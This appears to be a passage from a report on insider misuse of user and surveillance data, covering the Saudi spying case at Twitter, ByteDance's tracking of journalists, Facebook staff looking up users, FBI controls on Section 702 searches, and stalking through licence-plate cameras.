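One contract worker pleaded guilty that September to unauthorised computer access. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2008) records that he had opened about 200 passport applications without permission, including those of presidential candidates. Most of those files cannot have been on an alert list of 38 names. If he was caught because he opened the candidates' files, a short list can expose someone who snoops widely enough to hit a flagged name. An employee who looked up only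 a former partner would never have set off an alert.

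## Insider spying at Twitter, TikTok and Facebook

In 2014 and 2015, two Twitter employees opened the private account details of people who criticised the Saudi government. Uber's staff had mostly looked people up for their own reasons, but a Saudi official cultivated both Twitter employees and paid one of them $300,000. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Wu (2019), describes the Twitter employees' searches almost day by day.

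Wu wrote her affidavit to support criminal charges, so it gives the prosecution's side. One of the two men, Ahmad Abouammo, later stood trial, and the rulings reprinted in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) complicate parts of her account. The other, Ali Alzabarah, left the country before prosecutors charged him and has not stood trial.

### A media manager and a luxury watch

Abouammo joined Twitter in November 2013 as a media partnerships manager for the Middle East and North Africa. He helped officials, journalists and celebrities use the service, and passed on their complaints about impostors and their requests for the badge that verified an account as genuine. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs. One visitor was Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. Binasaker asked Abouammo to get the prince's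 account verified, an ordinary request for someone in Abouammo's job.

They met again in London that December. Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. Twitter required staff to report any gift worth more than $100. The two also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account with over a million followers that alleged corruption in the royal family.

A week later, Abouammo opened @mujtahidd's record in Profile Viewer, an internal tool that displayed users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which can show roughly where someone is connecting from). He opened it on six more days before the end of February 2015. Binasaker's first payment of $100,000 reached a relative's bank account in Lebanon on 13 February, when Abouammo had already opened the record on five of those seven days. Binasaker made two more payments of $100,000 after Abouammo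 left Twitter in May.

Wu writes that neither man needed to see users' private information for his job. At the trial, however, witnesses explained that Twitter had given partnerships managers Profile Viewer so they could assess complaints and verification requests. So Abouammo could have offered a plausible reason for at least some of his searches. Binasaker had even emailed him a file accusing @mujtahidd of breaking Twitter's rules and Saudi law.

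Abouammo would have found it harder to justify searching for @HSANATT, an account that Binasaker had reported for impersonating a Saudi official. He looked up its owner's email address after Twitter had already suspended it. If Profile Viewer had required an open case for each search, it might have blocked this search and still let him open @mujtahidd.

The tool's design also helped Abouammo's defence. Profile Viewer displayed contact details whenever someone opened a profile, so his lawyers argued that nobody could prove he had looked at them. Prosecutors had no message in which he passed the details to Binasaker, and relied on the payments, the timing of the searches and his admission to the FBI that Binasaker had pressed him to open the account. If the tool had hidden phone numbers and email addresses until a user asked for them, the access log would have been better evidence of whether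 he had looked at them.

### Six thousand accounts in six months

Alzabarah was a site reliability engineer who helped keep Twitter running, a job that did not involve looking at individual accounts. Abouammo introduced him to Binasaker, and on 14 May 2015 Alzabarah flew to the Washington area for less than 12 hours to meet him.

He had not opened any user's private data since 24 February, but on 21 May, a week after the trip, he opened @mujtahidd's. By 18 November, according to Wu, he had opened the data of more than 6,000 users without authorisation. He opened about 5,500 of these accounts in under 12 hours on 14 June, possibly by running bulk searches of Twitter's internal databases.

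The clearest evidence that Alzabarah passed information on comes from 6 June. Between about 12:20 and 12:50 that afternoon, he accessed four users' accounts. At 5:33, Binasaker saved a note about the same four users in his email account. For one of them, the note gave an estimated age, an IP address and the time of a login that morning. Another entry described a user who normally hid his connection but had revealed an IP address once, 12 days earlier.

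Saudi Arabia also had a lawful way to get some of this information. US law lets companies give user data to a government voluntarily if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Twitter granted several such Saudi requests on the day they arrived. Its standard reply gave the account's registration details, devices and 48 hours of login addresses.

Alzabarah could see much more, including a log of a user's actions on Twitter. He could also look up users when nobody had claimed an emergency. He opened @mujtahidd on at least nine days, and Saudi Arabia made no emergency request about that account during that period. On 29 May he opened two other accounts between phone calls with Binasaker, and the Saudi government requested data on both later that day. This sequence suggests that officials may have used him to check which accounts were worth a formal request.

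Some of the people he looked up may have been dangerous. One account he opened on 29 May had posted pictures of an improvised bomb. But he also opened the account of a well-known critic of the royal family who had asylum in Canada.

His private notes suggest he wanted more than money. In one, he complained that he got no credit for his help and wrote that he wanted a permanent position to secure his family's future. In another, he asked whether a newly announced reward applied to "us". Wu believes he meant a $1.9 million reward for information that would prevent terrorist attacks.

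### Signals in the access logs

A Twitter system called Guano logged each use of Profile Viewer. These logs and Twitter's other records contained several signs of misuse, but most would have meant little unless someone compared them with information kept elsewhere.

| Signal | Evidence | What a reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Role mismatch | An engineer who maintained the site opened individual users' records | His job duties |
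| Sudden burst | No searches for almost three months, then about 5,500 accounts in one day | His earlier activity |
| Overlap with government requests | Saudi Arabia had made emergency requests about at least 33 of the accounts | Twitter's file of requests |
| Searches during leave | Alzabarah kept opening accounts while in Saudi Arabia in July and August | Leave and travel records |
| Shared interest in one critic | Two employees in unrelated jobs opened @mujtahidd on at least 16 days between them | Both employees' logs |

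The role mismatch was the easiest of these to act on, because Twitter could have fixed it before any search took place. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah may have had "grandfathered" access to Profile Viewer. Access is grandfathered when an organisation tightens its rules for new users but lets existing users keep their old permissions. If Twitter had periodically reviewed whether a site reliability engineer still needed the tool, it could have removed his access even if no one suspected him.

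An hourly limit on how many accounts an employee could open might have stopped most of the searches on 14 June. It would not have protected @mujtahidd, the only account Alzabarah opened on 21 May. Foreign governments may care far more about a handful of people than about thousands, so such a limit can block most searches and still miss the most harmful ones.

The overlap with government requests is striking in hindsight, particularly on 18 July, when Alzabarah opened three accounts a day after Twitter had granted Saudi requests about them. But the staff who process such requests presumably open the same accounts, so an alert based on overlap alone would flag them too. To be useful, the alert would also have to check the employee's role. Similarly, Abouammo's lawyers pointed to logs showing that other employees had opened @mujtahidd, which is unsurprising for a famous account that attracted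 complaints.

Abouammo would have been much harder to spot than Alzabarah. His job gave him a reason to have access to the tool, he made few searches, and he dealt with Saudi officials openly as part of his work. On 22 January 2015, a day when Binasaker called him seven times, he looked up the email address linked to King Salman's account. The lookup may have been legitimate, since he was helping the new king's team with an announcement around the time of King Abdullah's death.

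### An outside warning and a flight to Saudi Arabia

Twitter does not appear to have found the misuse through its own monitoring. According to a New York Times report cited by the appeals judges, Twitter was warned in late 2015 that Saudi operatives had groomed Alzabarah. Seth Wilson, who led the company's threat management team, testified that he had used Guano to investigate both men's searches. The logs were good enough to reconstruct what had happened, but only after someone knew which employees to investigate.

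Twitter confronted Alzabarah on 2 December, more than six months after he first accessed the @mujtahidd account. He admitted looking at accounts without authorisation but said he did it out of curiosity. The company put him on leave, took his laptop and escorted him out. By 7 a.m. the next day he was boarding a flight with his wife and daughter on the first leg of a trip to Saudi Arabia. He resigned by email while in the air.

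Removing his access ended the searches, but the confrontation also gave him time to escape. FBI agents observed some of his movements that evening. Within a month he was using an email address at a foundation run by Binasaker, where he joined a team that monitored and manipulated social media for the Saudi government. Prosecutors did not charge him until 2019.

After December 2015, Wu writes, Twitter restricted user information to staff whose duties required it. Peiter Zatko, who led security at Twitter from November 2020 to January 2022, later claimed in a whistleblower complaint that about half of the company's 10,000 employees still had access to live systems and user data. He also claimed that insider threats were "virtually unmonitored" and that nobody logged what engineers did in the live systems.

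Twitter had fired Zatko, and his complaint concerns a later period than the Saudi searches. His claims and Wu's could both be true, because Twitter may have tightened access to Profile Viewer but left the databases behind it open to engineers. Prosecutors made a similar distinction when Abouammo's lawyers used the complaint to question the logs. According to the US Supreme Court appendix, the trial judge noted that Zatko had not mentioned Guano.

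### Abouammo's convictions after the Supreme Court ruling

In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts and acquitted him on five fraud counts. That December the judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000, the value of the watch and money he received as bribes, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced To 42 Months In Federal Prison*.

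At sentencing, a woman testified that the authorities in Saudi Arabia had detained her brother, a Red Cross worker there, for running a satirical Twitter account, and had tortured him. He has since disappeared. The appeals ruling does not link his arrest to a particular search by either employee.

The appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024 but threw out the sentence. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024) explains that the trial court had used an outdated measure of the victims' losses. Abouammo left prison in June 2025. Collins's *Justices to hear argument on whether a crime's "contemplated effects" can expand* (2026) reports that the trial court then resentenced him to time served, followed by two years of supervision.

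The US Supreme Court overturned one of Abouammo's convictions in *Abouammo v. United States*, decided on 11 June 2026. When FBI agents visited his Seattle home in October 2018, he went upstairs, created a false invoice to explain a $100,000 payment and emailed it to them. Prosecutors tried him for this in San Francisco, where the investigation was based. All nine justices held that the trial on that charge should have taken place in the district that includes Seattle, because the crime was complete once he had falsified the document.

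The ruling left Abouammo's other five convictions in place, according to the Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. They are for acting as an unregistered foreign agent, conspiracy, fraud and two counts of money laundering. The Supreme Court reversed the obstruction conviction because he was tried in the wrong place, not because of any doubt about his searches, and sent the case back to the appeals court. Prosecutors may be able to retry him in Seattle, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a defendant can be retried after a trial in the wrong place. He has already served his prison term.

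In October 2026, Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026) described a more recent espionage case, in which an OpenAI engineer who had previously worked at Meta allegedly planted a recording device in an executive conference room. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that a court has since released him on bond, and his lawyer says he looks forward to defending the case. The spying that prosecutors allege did not involve a data tool, so tighter permissions on user records would not have prevented it.

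### ByteDance's leak investigators

Alzabarah and Abouammo broke their employer's rules to help an outsider. At ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, employees whose job was to investigate misconduct misused data in 2022.

Members of the internal audit department wanted to find out who was leaking company information to the press. They obtained TikTok data about journalists, including Emily Baker-White, who had reported on the company for BuzzFeed News, and Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times. They compared the journalists' IP addresses with those of ByteDance employees to see whether a reporter and a suspected source had been in the same place. They did not find the source of the leaks.

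Baker-White, by then at Forbes, reported in October 2022 that the department had planned to monitor the locations of particular Americans. TikTok publicly disputed the story. In December, after an outside law firm investigated, ByteDance admitted that staff had obtained the journalists' data. The public learned of the episode through the press, as it had learned of Uber's tracking of Bhuiyan.

Requiring a written reason would have been little help here, because the investigators had a plausible one. They were looking for the source of leaks, as companies do, and a manager who wanted to find it might well have approved the search. ByteDance's chief internal auditor, who lost his job over the affair, led the team, so his approval would not have been an independent check.

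Software that protected journalists' accounts by checking for their names might have failed too. Criddle later told the BBC that she had run her TikTok account under her cat's name, so such software would have missed it, although the investigators still connected it to her.

ByteDance said that nobody who took part in or oversaw the plan still worked there. It also reorganised the audit department and removed the department's access to US user data. These changes made the response stronger than dismissals alone, since the next leak investigators would face the same temptation. An investigator who needs a user's records could instead ask a separate team to retrieve them, giving a reason for the request.

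### Facebook's engineers and the WhatsApp lawsuit

Facebook's problem was closer to the NSA's. In *An Ugly Truth* (2021), the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang report that Facebook fired 52 employees between January 2014 and August 2015 for exploiting their access to user data. Most were men who had looked up women they were interested in. One engineer used a woman's location data to find her after she left him during a trip to Europe.

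That is between two and three dismissals a month, so Facebook was evidently catching some offenders, but the dismissals did not stop other employees from doing the same. Alex Stamos, who became the company's security chief in 2015, believed many more had probably gone undetected.

According to Frenkel and Kang, more than 16,000 employees could see users' private data when Stamos raised the problem with Mark Zuckerberg and other executives that September. He proposed cutting the number to fewer than 5,000, with fewer than 100 able to reach the most sensitive information, such as passwords. Facebook had given its engineers wide access since its early days so they could build and fix things without waiting for permission. Engineering managers objected that new restrictions would slow engineers down.

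That was a real drawback, but it affected the managers' own teams, while open access mostly harmed users who would never learn that someone had looked them up. Facebook could also have removed much of the access without slowing anyone down, because much testing can use invented accounts. When the book appeared, Facebook said that it had zero tolerance for abuse, had improved its detection and training since 2015, and was still reducing engineers' need to see some kinds of data.

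In a lawsuit filed in September 2025, Attaullah Baig alleges that about 1,500 engineers at WhatsApp, which belongs to Facebook's parent company, Meta, had unrestricted access to user data and could copy it without detection or an audit trail. Baig describes himself as WhatsApp's former head of security. His claim concerns data such as contact details and IP addresses. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them.

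Baig says Meta retaliated against him for raising these and other security problems. Meta replies that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims distort its work. Like Spangenberg at Uber, he is suing a former employer and has an interest in making its controls look weak. Meta can check the number of engineers with access against its permission records. But if those engineers left no usable log, as Baig alleges, neither he nor Meta could say how often anyone had misused that access.

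## FBI searches of intercepted communications

Since 2019, FBI employees have had to record a reason before reading intercepted messages that they found by searching for an American. The FBI has tightened this rule twice, and Justice Department (DOJ) lawyers have reviewed searches throughout, so there is unusually detailed evidence of what requiring written reasons achieves. Much of it appears in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered from the DOJ's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General.

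Most of the violations were careless or mistaken. Employees looked people up for work without good enough grounds, or searched a database they had not meant to include. The study describes no cases like those of the NSA analysts who listened to their partners' calls.

### What a search must satisfy

The government collects foreigners' communications under Section 702, and the FBI receives only those that bear on its own full national security investigations. In 2024, these investigations covered about 3.67% of targets. The communications the FBI receives still include messages from Americans. A US person query is a search for a name, phone number, email address or other term that identifies an American. Critics call these queries "backdoor searches" because the government would need a court's permission to intercept an American's messages directly.

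Every search of the data, whether for an American or a foreigner, has to meet a three-part test known as the query standard:

- The employee's purpose must be to find foreign intelligence.
- The employee must have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find it.
- The search must be narrow enough to avoid bringing back much else.

The test applies to the search, regardless of what it finds. An FBI agent who mistypes a suspect's email address in a search has broken the rules, because no facts suggested that the misspelt address would lead to intelligence.

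Staff can also run a batch query, which searches for many terms at once under a single justification. If that justification is inadequate, one decision can produce thousands of violations.

For several years after 2008, DOJ's National Security Division, whose lawyers review the FBI's searches, found few serious problems. From about 2016 it found more and more improper searches, many of them due to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard for searches. For example, staff searched the data for groups of people to find anything derogatory, without asking whether each person was likely to appear in it.

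In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme largely in secret, ruled that the FBI's practices violated both the law and the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. The judge noted that the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center already made their staff write down why a search for an American was likely to find foreign intelligence, but the FBI did not.

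### Reasons from a drop-down menu

In 2019 the FBI changed its search systems to prompt users to state whether each search term identified an American. If the user said yes, the system hid any Section 702 messages until the user gave a reason. Users could write their own reason or pick one from a menu of common situations, such as a search for the subject of an investigation.

DOJ reviewers reported more large violations in 2020 and 2021. These included a batch query of people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, searches for people suspected of involvement in the attack on the US Capitol, batch queries of more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and searches for members of Congress. In each case, the FBI employees lacked specific facts suggesting that the search would find foreign intelligence or, as the rules then also allowed, evidence of a crime.

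The menu was badly suited to the problem because the standard requires facts about a particular person, and an employee could select an option describing a type of search without knowing any. In September 2021 the court questioned whether selecting an option counted as a written statement of facts. It also called the FBI's reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient", which meant that an employee who had learned that reading could give an honest reason and still break the rules.

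The system also asked for a reason only if the user labelled the search correctly. Reviewers found more than 60,000 wrongly labelled searches in 2021, many of them from large batches. In over 90% of the mislabelled searches, the user had searched for an American without saying so, so the extra protections did not apply.

### Leaving the data out by default

Many employees had not meant to search intercepted messages. One FBI system let them search many databases at once, and it included the Section 702 data unless they opted out. The FBI had chosen that default so that nobody would miss a warning of an attack, but it meant that someone running a routine check could search Americans' private messages without realising it.

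In June and August 2021, on instructions from DOJ's leaders, the FBI reversed the setting in its two main search systems. Users now had to choose to include the data, and a reminder could appear when they had left it out. Over the next three months, searches for Americans went into what the court called "a precipitous decline", with no apparent explanation other than the new setting. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General judged that the change had a major effect on violations because it eliminated most accidental ones.

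Default exclusion applies least privilege to each search without changing the employee's permissions. An employee who needs the data can still reach it with one extra step. Unlike requiring a written reason, this control doesn't depend on the user understanding the query standard, but it doesn't stop someone who deliberately includes the data. In September 2023 the FBI went further and removed intercepted communications from the multi-database system.

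The FBI's internal auditors sampled searches from before and after the 2021 changes. The share that met the query standard rose from 82% in the year to March 2021 to 96% between July 2021 and March 2022. The auditors set out to test default exclusion, approval for batch queries and new training together, so their figures don't show the effect of each. But the improvement came before the FBI introduced penalties for careless searches or required a lawyer's approval for every search for an American.

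### Approval for batch queries and sensitive names

Between 2019 and 2021, reviewers traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batches of queries. From June 2021, an FBI lawyer had to approve any batch that would produce 100 or more queries, and in September 2023 the FBI extended the rule to every batch. Since then, reviewers have found only two batch searches that failed the query standard.

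Part of the improvement came from staff running fewer batches. Lawyers approved 153 batches between March and November 2022, and 29 in the 21 months from September 2023. FBI witnesses thought the approval rule had caused at least some of this decline. Legal review is a sensible check on batches because the effort doesn't grow with the number of people affected, so one conversation about a list of 19,000 donors could have prevented a violation for each of them.

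In March 2022 the FBI added a rule requiring approval for searches on sensitive names. The deputy director and a senior lawyer had to approve a search for a public official, a candidate, a political organisation or a journalist. A search for a religious organisation or one of its prominent members needed only a lawyer's approval.

Paul Abbate, deputy director until January 2025, told the inspector general that he read each request in detail and asked whether the FBI could get the information less intrusively. He said he had refused several, some because of "optics". Another witness remembered two or three refusals. The FBI kept records only of the requests it approved, so nobody could check these accounts of refusals.

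Without a record of refusals, it is hard to tell a careful approver from one who signs everything. The inspector general recommended that the FBI keep such a record. The FBI objected that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The inspector general replied that a spreadsheet in the deputy director's office would be enough.

The process could be slow, with some requests waiting weeks or months. But in the year after April 2024, reviewers found no sensitive search that failed the query standard, though nine lacked the required approval. For seven of these, an employee had correctly written on the request form that the searches concerned the media and needed the deputy director's approval. A lawyer approved the form without reminding the employee to get that approval. The employee then ran the searches without marking them as sensitive, so the system didn't prompt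 the employee to get it.

### Reasons written before the search

In autumn 2021, after the court's criticism, the FBI replaced the menu with a text box where users had to give the specific facts behind each search for an American. They filled it in after running the search but before opening the results. Reviewers then found that some employees had used workarounds to read the messages without entering a reason. In September 2023 the FBI closed this gap by requiring the reason before the search could run.

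The share of DOJ-reviewed searches that failed the query standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the year after April 2024. The inspector general agreed with DOJ's reviewers that written reasons for searches had probably contributed, because they made employees think through the standard first. But the FBI adopted so many changes in so few years that the inspector general did not try to measure the effect of any one of them.

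Requiring staff to write down the facts that justify a search works well against carelessness but less well against dishonesty. An FBI agent who has to explain why a donor's name might appear in a foreign spy's email may realise that there is no reason to expect it. But one FBI employee labelled an American as a foreigner to see the results of a search without writing a reason, even though the search met the standard. Someone with an improper motive could presumably do the same, or make up a reason.

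People also read the reasons FBI employees recorded for their searches, which does not happen in every system that collects reasons. Auditors often ask employees about searches from weeks or months earlier. An employee who recorded no reason, which the rules still allow for searches about foreigners, may no longer remember why they ran the search.

### Penalties for careless searches

In June 2023, after members of Congress asked what happened to employees who broke the rules, the FBI introduced escalating penalties. It refers suspected intentional or reckless misuse to its Inspection Division. An employee who is negligent loses access until they complete retraining. After a second finding of negligence within two years, a lawyer must approve all of the employee's searches for two weeks to a year. After a third, the employee loses access while a senior official decides whether they should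 ever get it back.

By 18 November 2024 the FBI had judged more than 800 cases under these rules and found negligence in six. One of the six involved the employee who mislabelled a search to avoid writing a reason. In the other five, employees had not applied the standard thoughtfully, for instance by running searches that FBI training gave as examples of what not to do. The FBI had referred only one employee for suspected intentional or reckless misconduct, over unapproved searches for members of media organisations. Nobody had been negligent twice, so the FBI had not used the harsher penalties.

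These numbers fit the view that nearly all violations were honest mistakes. However, the FBI was judging its own staff, and some of the employees it cleared had searched for people who lacked a sufficient link to a foreign power. The inspector general thought the penalties had probably improved compliance but couldn't say by how much. The FBI also made compliance part of field office leaders' yearly assessments, which can affect their bonuses and promotions. The inspector general couldn't determine whether this change had any direct effect.

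### A lawyer's approval and an audit for every search

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The act wrote many of the FBI's existing rules into law and added some new ones. An FBI supervisor or lawyer now had to approve every search for an American in advance, unless the search could help avert a threat to someone's life or safety. The FBI chose to let only lawyers give this approval. DOJ also had to audit every such search within 180 days, and its reviewers start on each week's searches the following week.

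Before 2024, reviewers had seen only a fraction of the FBI's searches, as the court pointed out in 2023 when it warned that serious violations might have gone unnoticed. For the year to 20 April 2025, they examined about 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as concerning Americans and found 127 violations, a compliance rate of 98.6%. Of the 127, 68 failed the query standard:

- In 37 searches, the employee had mistyped the search term.
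- Another 13 were too broad, nearly always because the employee left out a limit that a lawyer had approved, such as a restriction to one type of case.
- In 18, the employee lacked enough facts to expect foreign intelligence.

Of the other 59 violations, 49 were searches that met the standard but lacked a lawyer's approval. Almost half of those 49 occurred in the first two months of the new rule.

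Only about one search in 500 lacked a sufficient factual basis. The typing errors and missing limits occurred because a lawyer approves the search on a form and the employee then types it into a separate system. Software that ran exactly what the lawyer had approved would have prevented most of the 68 failures. FBI staff suggested building the approval forms into the search system, but witnesses described that system as "antiquated" and "brittle", and the FBI cannot add the feature until it moves the data to a replacement.

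The DOJ Office of the Inspector General accepted the reviewers' judgements without re-examining individual searches, and warned that one good year did not prove the problem was over. The audit also depended on employees labelling their searches correctly, because a search for an American labelled as a search for a foreigner would not appear on the list.

To look for such mistakes, reviewers examined 10,667 searches that employees at 18 field offices and one headquarters division had labelled as concerning foreigners. They found 149 violations, including 64 searches for Americans, most of which lacked approval. Another 43 came from one employee who searched for junk email to mark it as unimportant, which broke the rules because the employee was not looking for foreign intelligence. The court has since approved an exception for clearing out junk email.

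### The filter that nobody counted

In August 2024, four months after the new law took effect, DOJ's reviewers learned of a function in the FBI's main search system that bypassed most of these controls. An employee could choose a case file, or a phone number or email address under surveillance, to bring up a target's communications. An "advanced filter" then listed everyone who had been in contact with the target. The employee could pick a name from the list and read that person's messages, even if the person was an American.

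The FBI did not class the use of one function for searching intercepted communications as a query. Staff could therefore use it without giving a written reason or getting a lawyer's approval, and the system didn't record each use. Auditors had promised to check every search for an American, but they never received these searches. DOJ's reviewers have no access to the system and have discovered functions like this one while watching FBI staff at work.

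DOJ promptly told the court about the filter, but took several months to conclude that using it was a query. In early 2025, DOJ had the FBI switch the filter off. The FBI then changed the system to record each use and show the usual prompts, and turned the filter back on later that year. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, the public learned of the problem from a March 2025 court opinion. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released that opinion only in September (ODNI, 2025).

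DOJ thought most of these searches would probably have met the query standard, because each one narrowed a search that had already complied. It found no sign that anyone had used the filter to look up politicians or journalists. But without logs, it couldn't test either conclusion. The narrowing is also only partly reassuring, because an agent may have had good reason to read a foreign suspect's messages but no particular reason to single out the suspect's American cousin. The rules on searches for Americans are meant to make the agent justify singling out the cousin.

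In Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, members of the Brennan Center argue that the FBI's compliance rate and its true search totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown. They add that nobody has said how long the filter was in use before August 2024, and they suspect that similar tools may exist elsewhere. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, is less worried. In CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026), he concedes that the missing data leaves some uncertainty but credits the 2024 law with a dramatic fall in searches for Americans.

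The Brennan Center is right about the compliance rate, because the 98.6% figure covers only searches that employees ran through the normal process and labelled correctly, which are the least likely to cause trouble. Gerstell's broader point also holds, because recorded searches began falling long before the 2024 law. Unless staff used the filter on an enormous scale, they were still searching for Americans far less often than in 2021.

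In March 2026 the court renewed approval for the surveillance but reportedly ruled that using a filter to look for Americans counts as a query. The American Prospect (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the court told agencies to "re-engineer" their filter tools to comply. CyberScoop reported that the government planned to appeal. The opinion is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far it concerns the filter the FBI had already changed, or other tools at the FBI and the NSA.

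The government was supposed to publish the opinion by 13 September, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which relays a WIRED story about two senators demanding an explanation. EPIC has since sued for the opinion's release.

### Counting the searches

Recorded searches for Americans fell by more than 99% between 2021 and 2024, but the most widely quoted figures do not all measure the same thing.

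| Reporting year | All searches | Repeated terms counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 852,894 |
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 |
| 2025 | – | 7,413 |

The FBI originally included repeated searches in its totals. It then began to count each search term once, so ten searches for the same email address counted as one. Searches fell by 52% from 2022 to 2023 when both years are counted the same way. Comparing the old figure for 2022 with the new one for 2023 would wrongly show a fall of 71%. Each reporting year runs from December to November.

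The 2021 total was also unusually high. Most of the increase over 2020 came from batch queries in a single investigation into foreign hackers who were trying to break into US infrastructure. The 2022 count was still 86% lower than the 2020 count.

The auditors counted 9,089 searches, more than the official 5,518 for 2024, because they included repeats and covered a different 12 months. The official count rose to 7,413 in 2025, possibly because employees had become less hesitant to search or because the FBI now records uses of the filter as queries.

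### Audit fatigue

In 2026 the staff of PCLOB, the federal privacy board, took a more favourable view of the FBI than the Brennan Center did. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a blog post in favour of renewing the law, the board's staff found that the FBI had implemented all the new rules and complied with them 98.5% of the time. They inferred that the rules were deterring unnecessary searches, but worried that agents had also become reluctant to run proper ones.

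Several FBI and DOJ officials described "audit fatigue" to the inspector general, meaning that employees avoid searching because of the paperwork and auditors' questions that follow. One office in DOJ and another in the FBI were reviewing every search for an American. Employees also used the term "FISA jail", after the initials of the surveillance law, when a colleague faced penalties for an improper search. Some cases took months to resolve, even when the employee had only made a typing error. Since many searches return nothing, an agent might decide that searching is not worth the effort.

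Missed searches could deprive the government of valuable intelligence. According to Michigan Public (2026), the government says it draws on Section 702 data for more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. But searches that are never run leave no record, so neither supporters nor critics of the new rules can show how many useful ones the FBI has missed.

The evidence for audit fatigue is mostly second-hand. Of the employees who told the inspector general about it, none who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves. They said they had heard about it from colleagues. Fear of punishment also cannot explain the largest fall in searches, which followed the change of default in 2021, two years before the penalties began. It could help explain the drop from 57,094 searches in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, but employees also faced a lawyer's approval and a full audit during that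 period.

One mid-sized field office provides some evidence that the paperwork is manageable. Since June 2023 it has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including searches for foreigners. Its staff said that the lawyers were not overburdened and that agents appreciated the "top cover" of having someone else's approval on file. The burden may depend on how many searches an office runs, since some larger offices asked for experienced supervisors to share the work.

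The FBI's internal auditors have also built a practice tool called Query Assistant, which the FBI planned to launch in August 2025. It rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk and explains why. It could catch mistakes before they become violations, but some staff feared that colleagues would drop a proper search as soon as the tool flagged it. During the inspector general's review, the auditors' national security unit had only three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen vacancies. The inspector general recommended that DOJ keep checking every search for an American while the FBI's auditors look at other things, which would also spare employees some duplicate questions.

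The Brennan Center would replace much of this internal review by requiring a court's permission for each search. The court would refuse an agent who applied with weak evidence, so agents would have less reason to fear punishment. When the FBI was running hundreds of thousands of searches a year, the government argued that this would overwhelm the courts. That argument is much weaker at 7,413 searches a year, although intelligence agencies still say that warrants would slow urgent investigations. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes a February 2025 ruling in which a federal trial court became the first to hold that these searches generally need a warrant. The case is on appeal.

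### The rules since the law lapsed

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it, but the surveillance did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and that the old law, including the court's oversight, still applies to them. The Brennan Center for Justice says the court issued its latest approvals on 17 March 2026, which keeps the programme going until March 2027. FBI employees can therefore still search the data, and they must still follow the search rules.

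If Congress does nothing before the approvals expire, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Members have introduced one bill to restore Section 702 unchanged and another that would require a warrant to search for information about Americans. EPIC reports that the programme's supporters are trying to reinstate it before the current session of Congress ends.

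The 2024 law's requirement that DOJ audit every search for an American was set to expire by 20 April 2026. In September 2025 the FBI told the inspector general that it would keep working with DOJ to review every such search.

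## Police searches of licence-plate camera records

Automated licence-plate readers are roadside cameras that record every passing vehicle. US police officers can use these records to trace a car's recent movements across much of the country after typing a one-word explanation, and often nobody reads it. At the FBI, a lawyer normally has to read and approve an employee's reasons before the employee can search intercepted messages for an American.

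### A shared network of cameras

The most widely used system belongs to the company Flock Safety. By August 2026 it had more than 120,000 cameras, which made 20 billion plate scans a month, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool for stalking* (2026). Each camera photographs a car's plate, colour, make and distinguishing marks, then uploads them with the time and place to a searchable database. By default, Flock kept this data for 30 days.

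Each police department decides which other agencies can search its cameras, and many share widely. The Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism (VCIJ at WHRO, 2025) found that outside agencies accessed data from Bridgewater, a small Virginia town with five cameras, 6.9 million times in 12 months. Few of the officers searching were probably interested in Bridgewater itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that wants cities to remove the cameras, says officers commonly search thousands of agencies' networks at once, even without reason to think the car they are looking for has left their area.

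To search Flock's licence-plate camera records, an officer logs in, types a plate number or describes a car, and fills in a reason. Flock doesn't require a warrant, but its system logs the search. Officers can also ask for an alert whenever a camera detects a particular car.

An officer who uses licence-plate camera records to track a partner has to keep searching, because a car's location changes all day. The repeated searches should make this misuse unusually easy to spot in an access log. Someone who snoops in a passport file may need to open it only once, because it rarely changes.

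### Officers who tracked their partners

The Washington Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. In 26 of the cases, investigators said the officers had spied on current or former partners, those partners' new partners, or women they wanted to meet.

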